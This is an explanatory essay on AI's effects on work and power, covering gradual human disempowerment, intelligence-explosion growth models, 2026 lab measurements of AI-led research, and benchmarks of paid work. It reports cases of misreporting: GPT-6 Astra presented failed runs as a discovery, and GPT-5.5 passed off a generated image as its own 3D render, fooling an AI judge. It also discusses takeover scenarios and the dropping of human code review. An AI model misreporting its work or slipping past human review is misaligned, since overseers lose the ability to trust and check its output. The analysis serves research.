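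Duvenaud also describes how people could lose their property through familiar legal steps. Property taxes already push some retired couples out of large houses, which makes room for families. A later government might consider it "criminally decadent" to let a few dozen people occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual minds, and tax those people accordingly. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that people couldn't keep a small income forever, but he thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position.

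### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It accepts much of the argument about ordinary citizens but doubts that all humans would lose power if AIs stayed obedient. As long as AIs can't own anything, all income goes to human owners, even if wages are zero. If AIs can own things, competition among copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, as in Korinek's model, and governments could tax more than half of anything they earn above that. Wealthy people would still decide what the economy produces, including most culture.

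*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the question of how, concretely, the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control. These leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to negotiate a deal. The notes therefore put the chance that everyone loses power to obedient AIs at about a tenth of the chance of either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

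In the online discussion, one author answered similar criticism by questioning how much control leaders have even now. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money from an institution and mostly serves its interests in return. AIs that are loyal to companies and ministries might therefore not be loyal to any person. Another author thought the outcome would depend on how hard it is for competitors to agree on limits. If it is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they could lose control even though they see it coming.

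Duvenaud calls good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it will be enough. Many people saw the First World War coming and still couldn't prevent it. Governments may also deny citizens AIs that would help them organize against the government.

The couple living on dividends lose their influence whether a few dozen people end up in control or nobody does. Their income could still depend on which happens, because a few human rulers might at least care whether other people have enough to eat.

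Some commenters argue that looking after people would be cheap. One estimates that food for everyone costs about 1 percent of the world's output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, giving everyone today's average standard of living would also take only about 1 percent of output. A company that paid for this alone could still lose to one that didn't, so the money would have to come from a tax on all companies. Even if help is affordable, people don't always get it. Many still go hungry today, although the world can afford to feed everyone.

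Matthew Barnett envisions a future in which AIs earn money and trade lawfully while people live on other income. This need not harm anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues could accept it as a description of relative disempowerment. But they would disagree with him that it would last, because people would no longer control the laws and payments that kept them comfortable.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to see what is happening and use AI to help fix it. It also argues that letting well-meaning AIs make decisions could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and badly informed. The first point is strong as long as people notice the problem while they still have votes, savings and useful skills. The second requires a great deal of trust, because people who had handed over most decisions might be unable to take them back if the AIs proved less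 well-meaning than they seemed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people, people would keep much of their leverage, but a stall after AI had taken over most work would help them far less.

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, meaning that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if some people are still alive. The figure covers both sudden takeovers and gradual losses, and he thinks the most likely path combines the two, with people slowly losing their influence before an AI or a small group abruptly takes the rest. If he counted a world of flourishing nonhuman beings as a good outcome, his estimate would fall to 5 or 10 percent. His pessimism is therefore mostly about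 whether humans and their values will survive competition.

### Spreading ownership and political power

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They first suggest measuring it, for example by having governments track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture it produces and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Duvenaud described an effort to combine such measures into a Gradual Disempowerment Index. But he thinks influence is hard to define, and that an obvious measure like the employment rate might be the wrong one to watch.

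Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AIs may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidize their participation in important work. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't.

Other proposals would give people more power directly. Each citizen could have an AI delegate that tracks legislation and bargains on their behalf. This might work well if the delegate is truthful and the government permits it, but many people may prefer an AI that flatters them. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes, though they doubt that putting everything to a popular vote would help, because it would leave the state more exposed to whoever or whatever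 shapes public opinion.

Drago and Laine propose three steps. The first is to protect the world against AI-enabled disasters such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so that governments have less reason to concentrate control of AI. The second is to build AI that makes people more productive, and later to give everyone an AI that works for them. The third is to make institutions more accountable to ordinary people. The second step conflicts with their prediction about companies. If an AI works better without a junior employee, businesses will not choose the version that keeps the employee unless the government subsidizes or requires it.

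A public fund like Norway's would spread the income from AI without relying on jobs. It would also give the government control over nearly everyone's livelihood, the danger Kulveit and colleagues see in redistribution. Giving citizens their own shares would avoid this, as long as they didn't sell. Like Bostrom, Duvenaud worries that if everyone were paid the same amount, the fastest-growing groups would collect a growing share of the total. He expects a guaranteed income would eventually need limits on reproduction.

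Two proposals from 2026 would affect this problem in opposite ways, though both had other aims. Noah Smith's proposed limits on data centers would keep governments dependent on human workers, at least in countries that adopted them. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, so some income could go to AIs instead of people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rules this out by assuming that AIs own nothing. A tax on AI-owned wealth could recover some of that income for people, as long as they had enough political power to collect the tax.

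## How fast AI improves once it does its own research

Governments need years to design, pass and enforce a tax on AI-owned wealth, and most other ways of protecting people's income and influence are just as slow. Whether there is enough time for them depends on how quickly AI improves once it does most AI research.

The hopeful views about wages depend on speed too. Noah Smith's argument relies on compute staying scarce. Chip factories take years to build, but better software can get more work out of existing chips. If researchers double each chip's output every six months, a job that takes 256 chips today will take one chip in four years. A student starting a four-year degree would have to guess which skills will still pay by graduation. Speed also matters in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse when automation outpaces saving.

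If AI takes 30 years to replace most workers, people can settle who owns it and who pays taxes while employers and governments still need them, but if it takes two years, they may have to live with the laws they had at the start. Norway had the advantage of already being a stable democracy when it found oil.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for very fast improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to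 make.

Good (1962) suggested that the main difficulty in reaching a machine that could design a better one was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but that turning it from an ordinary baby into a baby Newton would then cost only a little extra. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

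The argument gives a reason to expect better and better machines, but it doesn't establish how long each one would take. If the second machine took a year to design, the third two years and the fourth four years, each could still be better than the last without anything like an explosion. Good also compared his machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people work on modern AI. A machine that could outthink any one of them might still make slower progress than all of them together, at least until its owners made enough copies.

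Because AI can be copied, the process could also start earlier than Good supposed. A company with 100,000 copies of an AI only as good as a competent researcher would have far more researchers than any laboratory employs.

Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence. If an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, how much more intelligence does it gain, and what can it gain by reinvesting that?

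An example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how progress could either speed up or slow down. Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and its first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

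### The growth equation

Economists describe research with an equation that makes the same point more generally:

dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵇ × Sˡ

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. (Earlier formulas used A for technology in general.) The left side is how much A improves per month, and S is research effort. The exponent l measures how much extra effort helps. If l is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, but l is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

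Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement:

growth rate = Sˡ ÷ Aᵇ

As long as people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so S grows in proportion to A. Replacing S with A gives:

growth rate = Aˡ⁻ᵇ

If l is greater than b, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If l is smaller than b, progress slows, and if the two are equal, software improves by the same percentage each month.

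Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ˡ times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long if l is 0.2 more than b and 1.15 times as long if l is 0.2 less than b.

The small difference between those numbers compounds. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under six months in the first case and about 20 months in the second. In the second case, the eleventh doubling takes another four months.

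Taken literally, the first case leads to infinitely good software in less than eight months, because the doublings shorten so quickly. That can't happen, since there must be a limit to how much work software can get out of a chip. The equation is therefore more reliable for the first few doublings than for the last. Nobody knows how far today's software is from the limit.

The slower case would still be dramatic for workers, since a thousandfold improvement in 20 months would take less than half the time of a four-year degree. Forethought works through a somewhat weaker feedback loop, in which each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought guesses that leading AI systems already improve by about that much each year, including the gains from new and better chips. How long the first doubling takes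 could matter to workers as much as whether progress later speeds up.

### What past research suggests about the returns

Forethought, a research organization, combines l and b into one number, r = l ÷ b, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

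This lets us estimate r from years when people did all the research. Epoch AI did so for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers. The table also shows what Epoch's central estimates would imply if AI did all the research on fixed hardware, l were 1, and the first doubling took a month.

| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
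| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 months |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.77 | 4.0 months |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false answers that meet a set of conditions) | 3.5 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90 percent range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which covers both a clear slowdown and a very rapid acceleration. Language models matter most because they are the most likely basis for an AI researcher. According to Forethought, an early internal analysis at Epoch AI suggested that returns for language models are at least as high as those for computer vision.

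Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A rougher analysis found that the cost of running a model at a given level has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimates a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

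Forethought thinks the doubling time might drop to a month or two once AI does all the research, because the chips that train a leading model can run a huge number of copies of it. But the first AI able to do the whole job might be very slow. If it needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The acceleration would then be delayed until AI needed less computing.

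Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds a more detailed model that also includes the size of that initial jump and the distance to the limits of software. However, its estimate of the returns isn't independent of the earlier paper's, because both papers draw heavily on the same research by Besiroglu and colleagues.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. It finds the evidence for high returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and calls for experiments to measure those returns. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study the obstacles to automating research, such as how many examples AI needs to learn something and whether it can keep learning on the job.

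A made-up example shows how much the choice of model matters. Software in some field doubles seven times while the number of researchers doubles five times, so r appears to be 1.4. But the compute available for experiments doubles ten times over the same period. If researchers and compute contribute equally to research effort, then effort has doubled seven and a half times and r is only 0.93, so the same data now imply a slowdown.

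### What could slow the feedback loop

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If each experiment uses 100 chips for a day, a company with 10,000 chips for experiments can run 100 experiments a day, whether it has 50 researchers or five million. Better researchers would choose better experiments, but adding more researchers would eventually leave most of them waiting for chips.

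If researchers and compute again contribute equally, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips increases research effort by only 41 percent. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. Of the five estimates in the table, only the one for Boolean satisfiability is above 2.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. If an experiment needs 50 chips instead of 100, the company can run 200 a day, and research effort can again keep up with software. This works as long as results from small experiments carry over to large models. If researchers can answer the important questions only with tests at nearly full scale, and companies keep using their gains to build more ambitious models, experiments may never need fewer chips.

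Training time also limits the pace. If each new model takes three months to train, an AI can go through at most four generations a year, however quickly it thinks. A company could use more efficient algorithms to shorten training or to improve the model, but it can't use the same gain for both. It can also improve an existing model with further training, better instructions or better tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved a model in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would.

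Some research tasks may be impossible to automate. The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back a whole process "weak links." If AI did 90 percent of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast, but further improvements in AI would not make it any faster. If AI did 99 percent, research would go at most a hundred times as fast. AI's improvements to itself can keep speeding up research without limit only if AI does all of the work, including whatever people now do to check and approve it.

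The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. But a company can remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code, and a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to do so. Human review will slow AI research only as long as companies choose to keep it or the law requires it.

When Restrepo extends his model to science, AI does all the essential research, and the growth of compute sets the rate at which technology improves. Growth can stay exponential even if the human population shrinks, but the model doesn't produce a singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time.

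He gets this result because he assumes that AI eventually stops becoming more efficient and that compute grows at a rate that doesn't depend on what the researchers discover. In the equation, S then depends on the number of chips and not on A, and technology eventually grows at l ÷ b times the rate of compute. If compute doubled every year and l ÷ b were one half, technology would double every two years. This reasonably describes a world in which software has reached its limits, but it doesn't rule out an explosion before then.

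Forethought's model holds hardware fixed to study software alone. But companies would keep buying chips, and AI would help design better ones, so an intelligence explosion could be more likely than the model implies.

Governments might also intervene to control the pace of AI progress. Forethought compares this possible reaction to the Covid pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell. If they slowed AI down when its progress seemed frightening and relaxed the limits when it seemed disappointing, growth might stay fairly steady. But they would have to notice the acceleration in time, and most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, which would reveal little about rapid progress in software.

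Smith's recommended limits on data centers have the same problem. They would still leave land and electricity for people. But the amount of work AI could do inside the permitted data centers might keep doubling, so the limits would do less to keep AI's labor scarce.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The companies that build AI are best placed to know whether AI has begun to improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests show what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies.

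Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure was widely repeated, including in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to Claude, and people still supervised the work.

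The increase is remarkable, but a 26 percent share of the work implies a modest gain in speed. Even if Claude's part took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). As with Jones's weak links, most of the acceleration would come as Claude's share neared 100 percent, and the last few percent could also be the hardest to automate. Six months of figures from one company aren't enough to tell whether Claude will get that far.

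That calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with projects that people lead. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated how much such help raises a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). He starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, and he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. On that assumption, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he considers.

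Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, so eight times as much code may be worth less than it seems. Doubling researchers' output also doesn't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. If compute for experiments matters as much as researchers do and stays the same, research effort rises by about 41 percent.

Choosing what to try next may be a better test of an AI researcher than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that put Claude at difficult points in real research sessions and compared its choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But the experiment tested single steps, and a research project is a long series of them in which an early mistake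 can waste weeks.

The same article reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete by itself has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months earlier. The equation predicts a shorter doubling time when progress accelerates. But companies were also spending much more on compute during this period, so AI's own research may not have caused the change.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The term "end-to-end" matters because AI can speed up many steps without shortening the whole process if the slowest steps take just as long.

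Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded different a few weeks later. He called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

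Kavukcuoglu's remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. AI could supply much of that effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making progress any faster. The four releases are weak evidence of acceleration because they are models with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not four successive generations. Kavukcuoglu also gave no figure for how much AI had contributed.

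Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI keeps making researchers more productive while people decide what to work on, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI builds its successors without people. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is on the second path. That path would be enough to transform the labor market, even if Good's intelligence explosion never happened.

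### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders can look for acceleration in AI progress by comparing the models that companies release. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale, so people can compare models even if they were evaluated on different tests.

Suppose the best score has been rising by 12 points a year, and a new model beats the record by six. That is half a year of progress at the old rate. If the previous record was only a month old, the new score is well above the trend.

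One score above the trend is weak evidence of runaway improvement. A series of equal gains, each taking less time than the last, would be stronger evidence. But companies keep adding chips, which could also produce that pattern, and the index measures how good the models are without distinguishing what made them better.

A steady rise in the index wouldn't rule out an explosion either, because the points have no natural unit. If each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points, a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in what AI can do with a given set of chips. The index also covers only models that Epoch AI can test, so a company could be much further ahead with a model it uses internally.

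The index may be more useful for assessing another fear, that one company's AI will improve itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. If that happened, the gap between that company's best score and its closest rival's should keep growing, unless it did not release its strongest models.

To measure the feedback loop directly, researchers would need to know how much software improves when research effort rises and the supply of chips stays the same. Anthropic's September measurements include how it divides its compute among uses, and the company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it with access to internal data. With several years of such figures from several companies, researchers could estimate l and b for AI research itself. But if r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes a month, the first ten doublings will be over in five months, before a yearly report could show them.

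## How much paid human work AI can do today

Even an AI that improves very fast in a laboratory will affect wages only when it can finish work that customers now pay people to do, and do it for less than people charge. Most tests of AI don't measure whether it can do paid work or at what price, because they consist of exam questions or short exercises that nobody would pay for.

### Real freelance projects

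The Remote Labor Index comes closer. To build it, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 240 projects, most of which came from these freelancers. Each project includes a written brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.

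One project is to make a 3D model and realistic pictures of a client's engagement ring with a different stone. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The AI has to deliver the finished product. Three human judges compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects it passes, with no partial credit.

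In October 2025, the best AI scored 2.5 percent. The work AIs submitted included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, houses whose appearance changed from one picture to the next, and empty or corrupt files. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

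In 13 months, the share of projects that still needed a professional fell from 97.5 percent to 58.7 percent. Better models don't explain all of the drop. In the July tests, each AI had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a larger budget and a second AI that criticized its drafts. A business could use the same methods, so the gain in finished work is real, but it overstates how much the models improved.

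The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI, which it calibrated on earlier models. The AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. In one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge could notice this only by inspecting the 3D file. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning that having one AI check another can create false confidence.

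Jobs that take people longer were not harder for AI. It failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to make some digital art that would have taken a person hours. Tabarrok predicted this kind of unevenness.

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out physical labor, teamwork, and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A nurse or an electrician does very little that resembles any of the 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues note that even an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people at the work the index excludes.

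### What an attempt costs

A client can let an AI try first and hire a person if it fails. Let F be the person's fee, p the chance that the AI succeeds, and c the cost of the AI's attempt, including the client's time to check it. Trying the AI first costs c + (1 − p) × F on average, while going straight to the person costs F. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if

c < p × F

The table shows the most that an attempt would be worth at three of the record scores.

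| Human fee | AI succeeds 2.5% of the time | 15.8% | 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (median project) | $5 | $32 | $83 |
| $632 (average project) | $16 | $100 | $261 |

In 2025, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* limited each AI's spending to $30 per project. An attempt that cost this much would not have been worth the money on either project in the table. The limit for Fable 5 was $150, which was still too much. If Fable 5.2 also spent $150, it would now be well worth trying on the average project, but not on the median one. Many attempts cost less than the limit. The judges took about 11 minutes to check each project, which would add $11 to a client's costs if her time is worth $60 an hour.

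The calculation assumes that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but in 2025 it did better on the cheap ones. The leading AI completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2 percent of total fees. However, a client who knew which kinds of work AI does well could use it only for those and save much more.

AI is already much cheaper than people at programming. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an AI's changes to real open-source software are good enough to adopt. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's best score was 49.1 percent and that it cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. If about half of its attempts succeed, each usable change costs around $13, the same as ten minutes of work by a programmer who costs her employer $80 an hour. Under Hendrickson's rule, a person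 competing for such a task could charge little more than $13 plus whatever the client saves on checking.

Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at a cheaper setting. Today's AI fails at many tasks however much the customer pays, so it doesn't meet Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can replace anyone.

For other tasks, the best AI costs too much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks. High prices may protect some workers for a while, as in Restrepo's example of the hotel receptionist, but only if cheaper models can't do the work either. Prices are also falling. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per word than the previous version.

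### A whole job compared with a list of tasks

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at the research organization Epoch AI tested whether AI could do their jobs. They gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

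In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Someone has to understand the experiment to catch a mistake like that, so a company can't just replace the researcher with a cheaper assistant who reads the final draft.

Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts so often that Epoch dropped chart-making from its test of AI on real work and now partly automates that task. Epoch ran the test again in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for an employee.

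Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a larger test covering 122 professional tasks from 55 parts of the economy, also shows a gap between getting tasks mostly right and completing them. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4 percent overall but passed only 45.9 percent of the tasks. If people keep their jobs because AI still makes a few mistakes, a modest improvement could let AI take over many tasks at once.

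Employees also have to keep track of changing duties and company rules, which ORGWorld tests with simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). If Fable 5.2's chance of success were the same every day, it would complete all five days of a workweek about one week in six.

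Most of the economy involves some physical work, by Korinek's estimate, and AI is progressing more slowly there, or at least its progress is harder to assess. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, calls the model "almost" AGI, but he counts only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

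*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 improved at robotics, and Anthropic says the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Software may therefore not hold robots back for long. But replacing a plumber also takes a robot that can work under a stranger's sink and costs less per visit than the plumber.

### Twice the code

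Programmers have used AI more heavily than almost any other workers, so their output should show what happens when AI does a large part of a job. The gains in writing code are large and growing. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials of early coding assistants with 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers who had an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a wide margin of error.

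*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share the company later had to undo didn't increase.

Reviewing the code was harder. AI came to write about 90 percent of the changes, and the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. Humans went from reviewing 89 percent of changes to 68 percent, while AI went from reviewing about 19 percent to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

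AI can increase developers' coding activity much more than it increases the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub before and after they adopted AI, matching them with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively brought the total gain to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But these developers started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software, as MIT Sloan reports.

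Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the job that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. The elasticity between workers with and without college degrees was almost 2.

A standard formula shows what 0.25 means. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other human work, both measured relative to their levels before AI. If the two matter equally,

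output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180 percent, C is 2.8 and output rises by 24 percent, not far from the 30 percent that Demirer and colleagues observed. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26 percent. Human effort has become more valuable, since ten percent more of it would now raise output by about 9.5 percent, compared with about 4.5 percent before AI.

This is how AI could raise programmers' pay while writing most of their code. However, the formula applies only if AI can't do the other work. At He and colleagues' company, AI was already taking over part of the review. If AI learns to do all of the other work, programmers lose the advantage of being the bottleneck.

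Programmers' pay also depends on whether customers want more software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. Use may take time to catch up. If it doesn't, companies could meet demand with fewer programmers, unlike in the history Narayanan described, where better tools led to far more programming jobs.

### Pay and hiring so far

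Freelancers are likely to feel the effects of AI early, because a client can stop hiring them without firing anyone. Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

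Siddiq and Zhang also found that in the exposed categories, education, work history, ratings and the rest of a freelancer's profile became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who gets the job, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand moved toward cheaper freelancers. A client who can get competent writing from almost anyone with an AI has less reason to pay extra for a good writer. Freelancers in these categories may keep their work but earn less.

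A more encouraging study, OpenAI and Upwork's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), looks at projects that involve AI, which have larger budgets than other projects. But larger budgets need not mean better pay (MakhanaMornings, *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay*, 2026). Among similar kinds of work posted in the same month, fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher for AI-related projects, while advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, so the higher budgets seem to pay mostly for more work.

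Both studies can be right, because a copywriter may lose clients while someone who builds AI systems for businesses gains them. The copywriter benefits only if she can learn to do the other job. The OpenAI study is also correlational, so it doesn't show that adding AI to a project caused the budget to grow.

Researchers analyzed 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI had helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. This would give companies a reason to hire fewer beginners, and it fits evidence cited by Catalini and colleagues that employment is falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.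 But companies also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or business slows, so the decline alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

None of these effects comes close to mass replacement. But Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4 percent. AI can now complete about 40 percent of the index's projects, so the data are little help in predicting what will happen to freelancers next.

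### What forecasters expected in the spring of 2026

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when a panel expected AI to beat top professionals at office work. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

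The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 once the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century is included.

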